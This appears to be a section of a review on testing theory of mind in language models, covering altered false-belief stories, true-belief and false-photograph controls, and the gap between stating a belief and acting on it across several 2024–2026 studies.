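
Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the missing step by stating one inference at a time. They used 14 stories about mislabelled transparent containers and ran each version 20 times. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the correct answer from two options.

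| Wording | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|
| The container is "transparent" | 20% |
| The container is "see-through" | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20% |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 40% |
| She looks at the container, then reads the label | 36% |
| She reads the label, looks and recognises what is inside | 90% |
| She reads the label, looks and recognises what the label says | 27% |
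| She reads the label, looks and visualises what is inside | 56% |

Explaining what "transparent" means made no difference, so GPT-4 probably didn't fail because it misunderstood the word. Saying that the character looked at the container helped somewhat, and saying that she recognised the contents removed most of the errors. The last two rows are controls. The sentence saying that she recognised the label is as long as the one about the contents but helped far less, and "visualises" refers to a mental state without saying that she knows what is in the container. GPT-3.5 reached only 54% with the most helpful wording.

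Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 was doing more than matching patterns but lacked robust theory of mind. The experiment shows that a model can score 20% and still have some relevant ability. However, the helpful sentence nearly gives away the answer. A respondent who knows that Anna recognised the ice cream only has to infer that she believes it is ice cream. GPT-4 had failed to infer what a person knows from what she looks at, and the researchers acknowledge that this inference is arguably part of theory of mind.

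The same question arises with harder tests. In *Algorithmic Primitives of Theory of Mind Benchmarks*, Yi, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked how much of the tests' difficulty comes from keeping track of events. Their system, PDDL-MIND, uses a formal language developed for planning problems. A language model converts the story into a starting situation and a list of actions. An ordinary program then checks whether each action is possible and updates the record of where everything is. The language model answers the question from that record.

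| GPT-4o's source of information | MMToM-QA (household actions) | MuMa-ToM (actions and conversation) |
|---|---|---|
| Story, with step-by-step reasoning | 61.4% | 41.8% |
| List of actions, without the program's checks | 77.4% | 79.6% |
| Checked record | 88.3% | 88.8% |
| People | 82.5% | 93.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also improved, from 40.5% to 79.3% on FANToM, the test about conversations that people join and leave. Yi and colleagues conclude that these tests mainly penalise unreliable tracking of events, not poor reasoning about beliefs. Better tracking removed most of the errors, but when they examined 40 of the errors that GPT-4o still made, 27 were failures of reasoning from a correct record, which is the kind of error the tests were designed to find.

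In PDDL-MIND too, the help included some of the ability being tested. The program records which objects each character has seen and which remarks each has heard. It therefore does much of the central step in the Sally-Anne task, which is working out that Sally didn't see the marble move.

The pattern of gains on MMToM-QA is also hard to explain by tracking alone. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 85.3% to 91.0% on questions about beliefs, but from 43.5% to 85.7% on questions about goals. Claude Sonnet 4.5 barely changed on beliefs (93.3% to 92.7%) but rose from 51.5% to 89.0% on goals. A clean record evidently made it much easier to infer what people wanted, even for a model that already answered most belief questions correctly.

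These studies show how to learn more from a failure, though they don't settle whether the models lacked theory of mind. After a respondent fails an altered item, the tester can supply one inference at a time, starting with physical facts such as transparency, and report which one restores the right answer.

### True-belief controls

In a true-belief control, the story stays almost the same but the character knows the truth. Sally stays in the room and watches Anne move the marble, so the right answer is that she will look in the box. Because the respondent doesn't have to reason about seeing through glass, this control tests more directly whether they give the false-belief answer by habit.

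*Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models* (Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn, 2026) applies this control to 17 open-weight models, using 192 versions of 12 stories by Trott and colleagues (2023). The character sees the object move in only half of the versions. The final sentence either mentions a thought ("thinks the book is in the…") or only an action ("goes to get the book from the…"). The order of the two locations also varies, so a model can't succeed by always picking the first or last one mentioned. The researchers compared the probabilities that each model assigned to the two locations.

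Larger models were better at false-belief stories but worse at true-belief ones. The clearest figures come from OLMo 2, a family of models with public training data. The researchers searched that data for the stories and found none. The table gives results at the end of initial training, before the developers taught the models to follow instructions. Model sizes are in billions of parameters ("B").

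| Model and final wording | False belief correct | True belief correct | Difference made by knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, "thinks" | 56% | 69% | 25 points |
| 7B, "goes to get" | 4% | 100% | 4 points |
| 13B, "thinks" | 94% | 19% | 13 points |
| 13B, "goes to get" | 54% | 90% | 44 points |
| 32B, "thinks" | 98% | 35% | 33 points |
| 32B, "goes to get" | 83% | 75% | 58 points |

The last column is how much more often the model chose the old location when the character had missed the move:

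difference = false-belief accuracy + true-belief accuracy − 100

A respondent who always gives the old location scores zero on this measure. The 13B model with "thinks" scores close to zero because its answers depended little on what the character had seen. If only false-belief stories were counted, its 94% would look better than people's 83%.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues trace much of the habit to the word "thinks". When people know that Bo went to the store and that Alex believes it, they usually say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". They tend to use "thinks" when the belief may be wrong, so a model can learn to associate the word with false beliefs. To test this, the researchers isolated the difference that "thinks" made to the internal activity of a 7B OLMo 2 model. Adding that difference to the model's activity on true-belief stories without the word lowered accuracy, and subtracting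 it on stories with the word raised accuracy.

The word "thinks" in a test question can bias people as well as models. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) tested 41 open-weight models on the same stories and reanalysed answers from 613 people. "Thinks" pushed both groups towards the false-belief answer, and the effect on people was within the range of the effects on models. But people responded more strongly than any model to what the character had seen. They were right 82.7% of the time across both kinds of story, against 74.5% for the best models. Testers should therefore ask questions both with and without "thinks", since the word hints at the false-belief answer.

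Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions reduced this problem somewhat, while further training for reasoning made it worse. These results are a poor guide to ordinary use, because the researchers measured probabilities before letting the models reason. The models were also much smaller than the leading ones of late 2026.

True-belief controls help answer the objection about missing inferences. If a respondent fails when Sally watches the marble move, a missed inference about glass can't be the reason. If the respondent passes that item but fails the glass-box version, a missing inference is the more likely explanation. The tester can also score each story and its true-belief version as a pair, giving credit only if every answer is right, as FANToM does.

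### The same structure without a mind

A new story can keep the structure of a false-belief task but remove the character's belief. In a false-photograph task, someone photographs a scene, the scene changes, and the respondent must say what the photograph shows. Like Sally's belief, the photograph is out of date, but the respondent doesn't have to reason about a mind.

Sahin and colleagues used this idea to study how Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from 2024, solves false-belief stories. They also wrote a version of the stories in Python code. The command "b = a.copy()" makes a separate copy of a list, which keeps its old value when the original changes. The command "b = a" only gives the same list a second name, so any change appears under both names. They copied the output of individual attention heads, which are small components of the model, from one prompt to another and recorded how the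 answer changed.

Much the same set of heads signalled that a belief, a photograph or a copied list was out of date. The pattern of effects for beliefs correlated at 0.90 with the pattern for code and at 0.76 with the pattern for photographs. A signal taken from photograph prompts shifted the model's answers about beliefs slightly more than one taken from other belief prompts. Transfer was weaker in some other directions, and the researchers leave open whether the model also has processes specific to beliefs.

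This counts against the idea that the model merely recites the Sally-Anne plot, since the Python version has no plot. It also suggests that the model relies on a general method for tracking outdated information. In people, by contrast, one brain region responds much more to false beliefs than to false photographs. That difference matters mainly if a test is meant to measure humanlike computation as well as behaviour.

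False-photograph tasks also help interpret a low score. A respondent who fails both the photograph task and the matching belief task may have trouble with outdated information of any kind, or with the format of the test. One who fails only the belief task has a problem more specific to reasoning about minds.

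## Testing whether a system uses what it can explain

With the altered stories in the last section, the tester still asks what a character thinks or will do. A tester can also set a task that the respondent can complete only by using that understanding. Suppose a respondent has explained that Sally still thinks the marble is in the basket. The tester then says that Sally must find the marble quickly and that nobody may speak to her, and asks where to put it. The right answer is "back in the basket", and a fluent explanation doesn't raise the score.

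Researchers often report the difference between the two scores:

gap = accuracy at stating the belief − accuracy at using it

Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) point out in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* that a gap near zero between explicit and applied accuracy can mean that a respondent is good at both or bad at both, so testers need to publish both accuracies.

### From a belief to a prediction

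Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *SimpleToM*, built a test from 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary takes the can to a supermarket cashier. Each story has three questions:

1. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? (No.)
2. Will she pay for the can or report the mould? (Pay.)
3. She pays. Was that reasonable? (Yes.)

The stories avoid words such as "sees" and "notices", so the respondent has to work out that nobody can see into a closed can. Language models wrote 3,600 stories, and the researchers kept those that three human checkers all approved. A respondent who guessed would be right half the time on each question.

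| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-4o's 15.3% is so far below guessing that it must reflect a systematic error. The model seems to have judged characters by facts that only the reader knew. In another story, Emily's neighbour sees her carrying a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside. When asked to think step by step, GPT-4o reasoned that the neighbour would worry about safety and call animal control, though the neighbour could not have known about the snake.

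The scores could have another explanation, because the character is unaware in every story and the right answer is therefore always "no" to the first question and "yes" to the third. A system that answered "no" to the first and third questions and guessed on the second would score about 100%, 50% and 0%, close to GPT-4o's results. The snake example suggests that GPT-4o was doing more than this, and rewording the judgement question didn't raise its score, or those of two other models, above 30%. But high awareness scores are weak evidence of understanding when one fixed answer earns full marks. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, scored 91.8% on awareness and did no better than guessing on judgement. The test lacks true-belief controls, such as a version in which Mary can see the mould.

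### What the recovery shows

Gu and colleagues then gave the models different kinds of help. The table shows the results for GPT-4o.

| Help | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| "Think step by step" | 62.8% | 39.2% |
| Reminder of its own answer about awareness | 82.8% | 42.2% |
| Step-by-step instruction to consider what each person is aware of | 87.4% | 86.7% |
| Reminder and that instruction together | 93.5% | 94.7% |

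The reminder added no information about the story that wasn't already in GPT-4o's own output, so the improvement suggests that the model often had the relevant belief available but failed to use it. But the prompts also indicated which consideration mattered, which removed the step that Wagner and colleagues describe as recognising that the situation calls for theory of mind. Like Claude's second answer about the shoe box, the assisted score shows what a model can work out after a prompt, not what a user would get.

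Part of the gain could also arise because the prompt makes the model more inclined to assume that characters are ignorant. Since every character is unaware, this would raise the model's score whether or not it reasons better. True-belief controls would reveal this, and a tester could also try an irrelevant reminder of the same length.

Saxena and colleagues found that help that improves a model's answers to one type of question can worsen its answers to another. Llama 3.1 8B predicted behaviour correctly in 28.9% of stories, and a reminder raised this to 63.2%. An answered example raised it to 66.0% but lowered accuracy on judgements from 26.2% to 14.0%. They conclude that such recoveries show that ordinary testing understates what a model can achieve, but do not establish that the model already had all the knowledge it needed.

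The size of the gap also depends on the testing method. The same Llama model scored 54.6% on judgements in Gu and colleagues' study, about twice its score in Saxena and colleagues' study. Gu and colleagues had the model write its answer, while Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities it gave to the permitted answers, which may account for some of the difference. Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026. The newest model in Gu and colleagues' results, GPT-5 from August 2025, still had a large gap.

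### Defining a concept and applying it

A similar gap appears outside social reasoning. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa et al., 2025) argues that exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will both define and write haiku incorrectly. The paper calls a set of questions a "keystone" if any person who answers all of them correctly must have understood the concept. A model has "potemkin understanding" if it answers the keystone questions correctly but misapplies the concept elsewhere.

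The researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and judged 94.2% of the definitions correct. They then tested each model on the concepts it had defined correctly. The models failed 40% of the time both when asked to produce an example that met certain constraints and when asked to edit one. When asked whether a given example fitted the concept, they were wrong about 28% of the time. The researchers reported this as a "potemkin rate" of 0.55, on a scale where guessing would score 1.

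*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that this scaling makes the failure rates look higher. The post halves all three rates, although according to the study only the classification rate was scaled. Its more serious objection is that people also memorise definitions they can't apply, and the study has no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues give only examples of mistakes they think nobody who understood the concept would make. The study therefore shows that these models often failed to apply concepts they could define, but not that people would fail less often.

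One could also object that a single definition is too easy a test of understanding. When the researchers required several correct classifications in addition to the definition, models that met this stricter standard did only modestly better on further examples.

Some failures may reflect trouble producing an example more than trouble understanding the concept. GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, filled in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognised that it didn't. As with ConceptARC's correct rules and wrong grids, the model may have known what was required but been unable to do it. The researchers see such contradictions as evidence of incoherence, which they measured by having models write an example or a non-example of a concept and later classify it. GPT-4o contradicted itself in about 32% of cases, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini in fewer than 2%. These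 models are all now old, and the difference between them is a reason to repeat the test on newer ones.

### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, distinguish "literal" theory of mind, predicting what others will do, from "functional" theory of mind, adapting one's own behaviour to them. Their simplest example is 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against a partner who always makes the same move. If that move is rock, a player who notices the pattern should keep playing paper.

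A win earns 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. The researchers measured regret, the points lost per round compared with the best possible play:

regret per round = (best possible total − actual total) / number of rounds

Perfect play has a regret of 0. Choosing the three moves equally often earns nothing on average, so its regret is 1. The researchers also asked each model to predict the partner's moves, and calculated what its regret would have been if it had played the best reply to each prediction.

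| Player | Correct predictions | Regret if it had used them | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 32B | 63.7% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.04 | 0.08 |

Llama 2 predicted the partner's moves almost perfectly but played about as well as random choice. An even mix of moves is the textbook strategy against an opponent who might exploit any pattern, but it fails to take advantage of an opponent who never changes. Mixtral still had a regret of 0.64 when the researchers put its prediction into the prompt before each move, even though 92% of those predictions were right.

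By contrast, the DeepSeek model, which produces a reasoning trace, was much better at playing than at predicting. A test consisting only of questions would have underrated it. But its skill was limited, and its regret in the same game rose to 0.91 against a partner whose moves depended on the previous round.

### Tests in which the system has to act

In *NCP-ExploreToM*, a test from *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026), models have to create beliefs in characters. For example, a model may have to make one character believe that an object is in one room when it is in another. The model can move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, but it can't tell them anything, so to succeed it has to control what each character sees.

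Each task has a matching version in which the model reads a story that achieves the goal and answers questions about it. The model passes only if every answer is right. The table gives results, calculated from the published counts, for the 440 tasks that involve false beliefs.

| Model | Passed the questions | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
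| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |

Scores on the questions barely predicted how differently these models would act. GPT-5 scored lowest on the questions and by far the highest on the tasks. Its answers to each task's questions also only weakly predicted whether it would complete that task. It completed 82% of the tasks whose questions it had passed and 73% of those whose questions it had failed.

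GPT-5 was also the only model to outperform the 40 human participants. The comparison is approximate because the participants used a click-and-drag display and had already passed two simple screening tasks. They did not take the question version, so we can't tell whether people also show a gap.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) sets harder tasks in a simulated household. Several agents run by language models have to complete a job, such as putting objects in the right places. Each agent knows different things, may be unable to enter some rooms and can send only a few messages. Afterwards, the researchers ask each agent what another agent knows.

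On the hard tasks, none of the seven models completed the same task in all three attempts, while they averaged 45.0% on the belief questions. Comparing these figures overstates the gap, because the 45.0% appears to be an average over single attempts. The table compares single attempts on both measures for four models.

| Model | Standard set: questions | Standard set: tasks | Hard set: questions | Hard set: tasks |
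|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 27.5% | 39.2% | 63.3% | 6.7% |
| Gemini Flash | 27.5% | 42.5% | 42.5% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 44.2% | 3.3% |
| o3 | 34.2% | 12.5% | 52.5% | 5.0% |

The gap on the hard set is still large, but the way the researchers made the tasks contributes to it. A program wrote new tasks from examples, and current models had failed 90% of the examples used for the hard set and 80% of those used for the standard set. Selecting for failed actions will tend to produce tasks on which models do worse at acting than at answering questions. On the standard set, both Gemini models did better at acting.

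Results like these may soon be outdated. *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which models had to choose actions without a reasoning trace. Models older than GPT-5 did no better than chance. Some recent models matched people at tracking what others knew but failed to track their own knowledge.

### What a failed action can mean

A respondent may know exactly what Sally thinks and still fail a task that depends on it, because it loses track of a long plan, forgets an earlier message or breaks a rule of the game. Failure therefore doesn't show that the respondent explained Sally's belief without understanding it.

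Riemer and colleagues' own results support this objection. They told Llama 3 70B its partner's actual next move in rock-paper-scissors, which left nothing to infer about the partner. The model's regret was still 0.24, about three times that of the simple learning program, which had to discover both the partner's habit and the rules for scoring. The researchers attribute the difficulty to reasoning over long records of play. That difficulty makes the model a worse partner, but it isn't a failure to understand the other player. Playing well is also ambiguous evidence of understanding, since the learning program did so just by keeping track of what had worked.

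To separate these causes, a tester can supply the belief and leave the rest of the task unchanged. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, did this with a persuasion game. The player must get a simple program to choose a particular proposal by disclosing some facts and withholding others. When players could see what the program knew and wanted, OpenAI's o1-preview succeeded 78% of the time and people 22%. When they had to find out by asking, people succeeded 29% of the time, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview. The model could evidently plan the persuasion, so it had trouble discovering what the program knew and wanted. But the version that requires asking also takes more turns, so it requires more planning.

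Juneja and colleagues used a similar control to screen their tasks, keeping only those that agents could complete when every agent had all the private information. This rules out tasks that are impossible because of, say, a blocked door. It doesn't isolate theory of mind, because giving agents all the information also removes the need to decide how to use a limited number of messages.

A cleaner comparison changes what the partner knows while keeping the task the same length. In Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues' *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), two copies of a model each receive a profession and must pick the same word from a list of four without communicating. Suppose a surgeon and a chef see "scalpel", "oven", "knife" and "house". If both know both professions, "knife" is the natural choice. If only the surgeon knows both, the surgeon should choose "oven", because the chef has no reason to think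 of surgery. If neither knows the other's profession, the researchers expect "house". Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word nearly every time in the first two conditions but struggled in the third unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. Planning and memory can't easily explain that difference, but it might arise because "house" is a less obvious choice than the other two. The test also used only ten sets of words.

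To test whether a system uses what it can explain, a tester needs at least three measurements on the same items: whether the system states the belief correctly, whether it completes the task when told the belief, and whether it completes the task unaided. The items should include true-belief controls. Any people in the comparison should complete all three measurements through an interface as close as possible to the system's.

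| States the belief | Succeeds when told it | Succeeds unaided | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | It doesn't reliably use what it can state |
| Yes | No | No | Planning, memory or the format is the obstacle |
| No | Yes | No | It hasn't worked out the belief |
| No | Yes | Yes | The question understates its ability, or the task has a shortcut |
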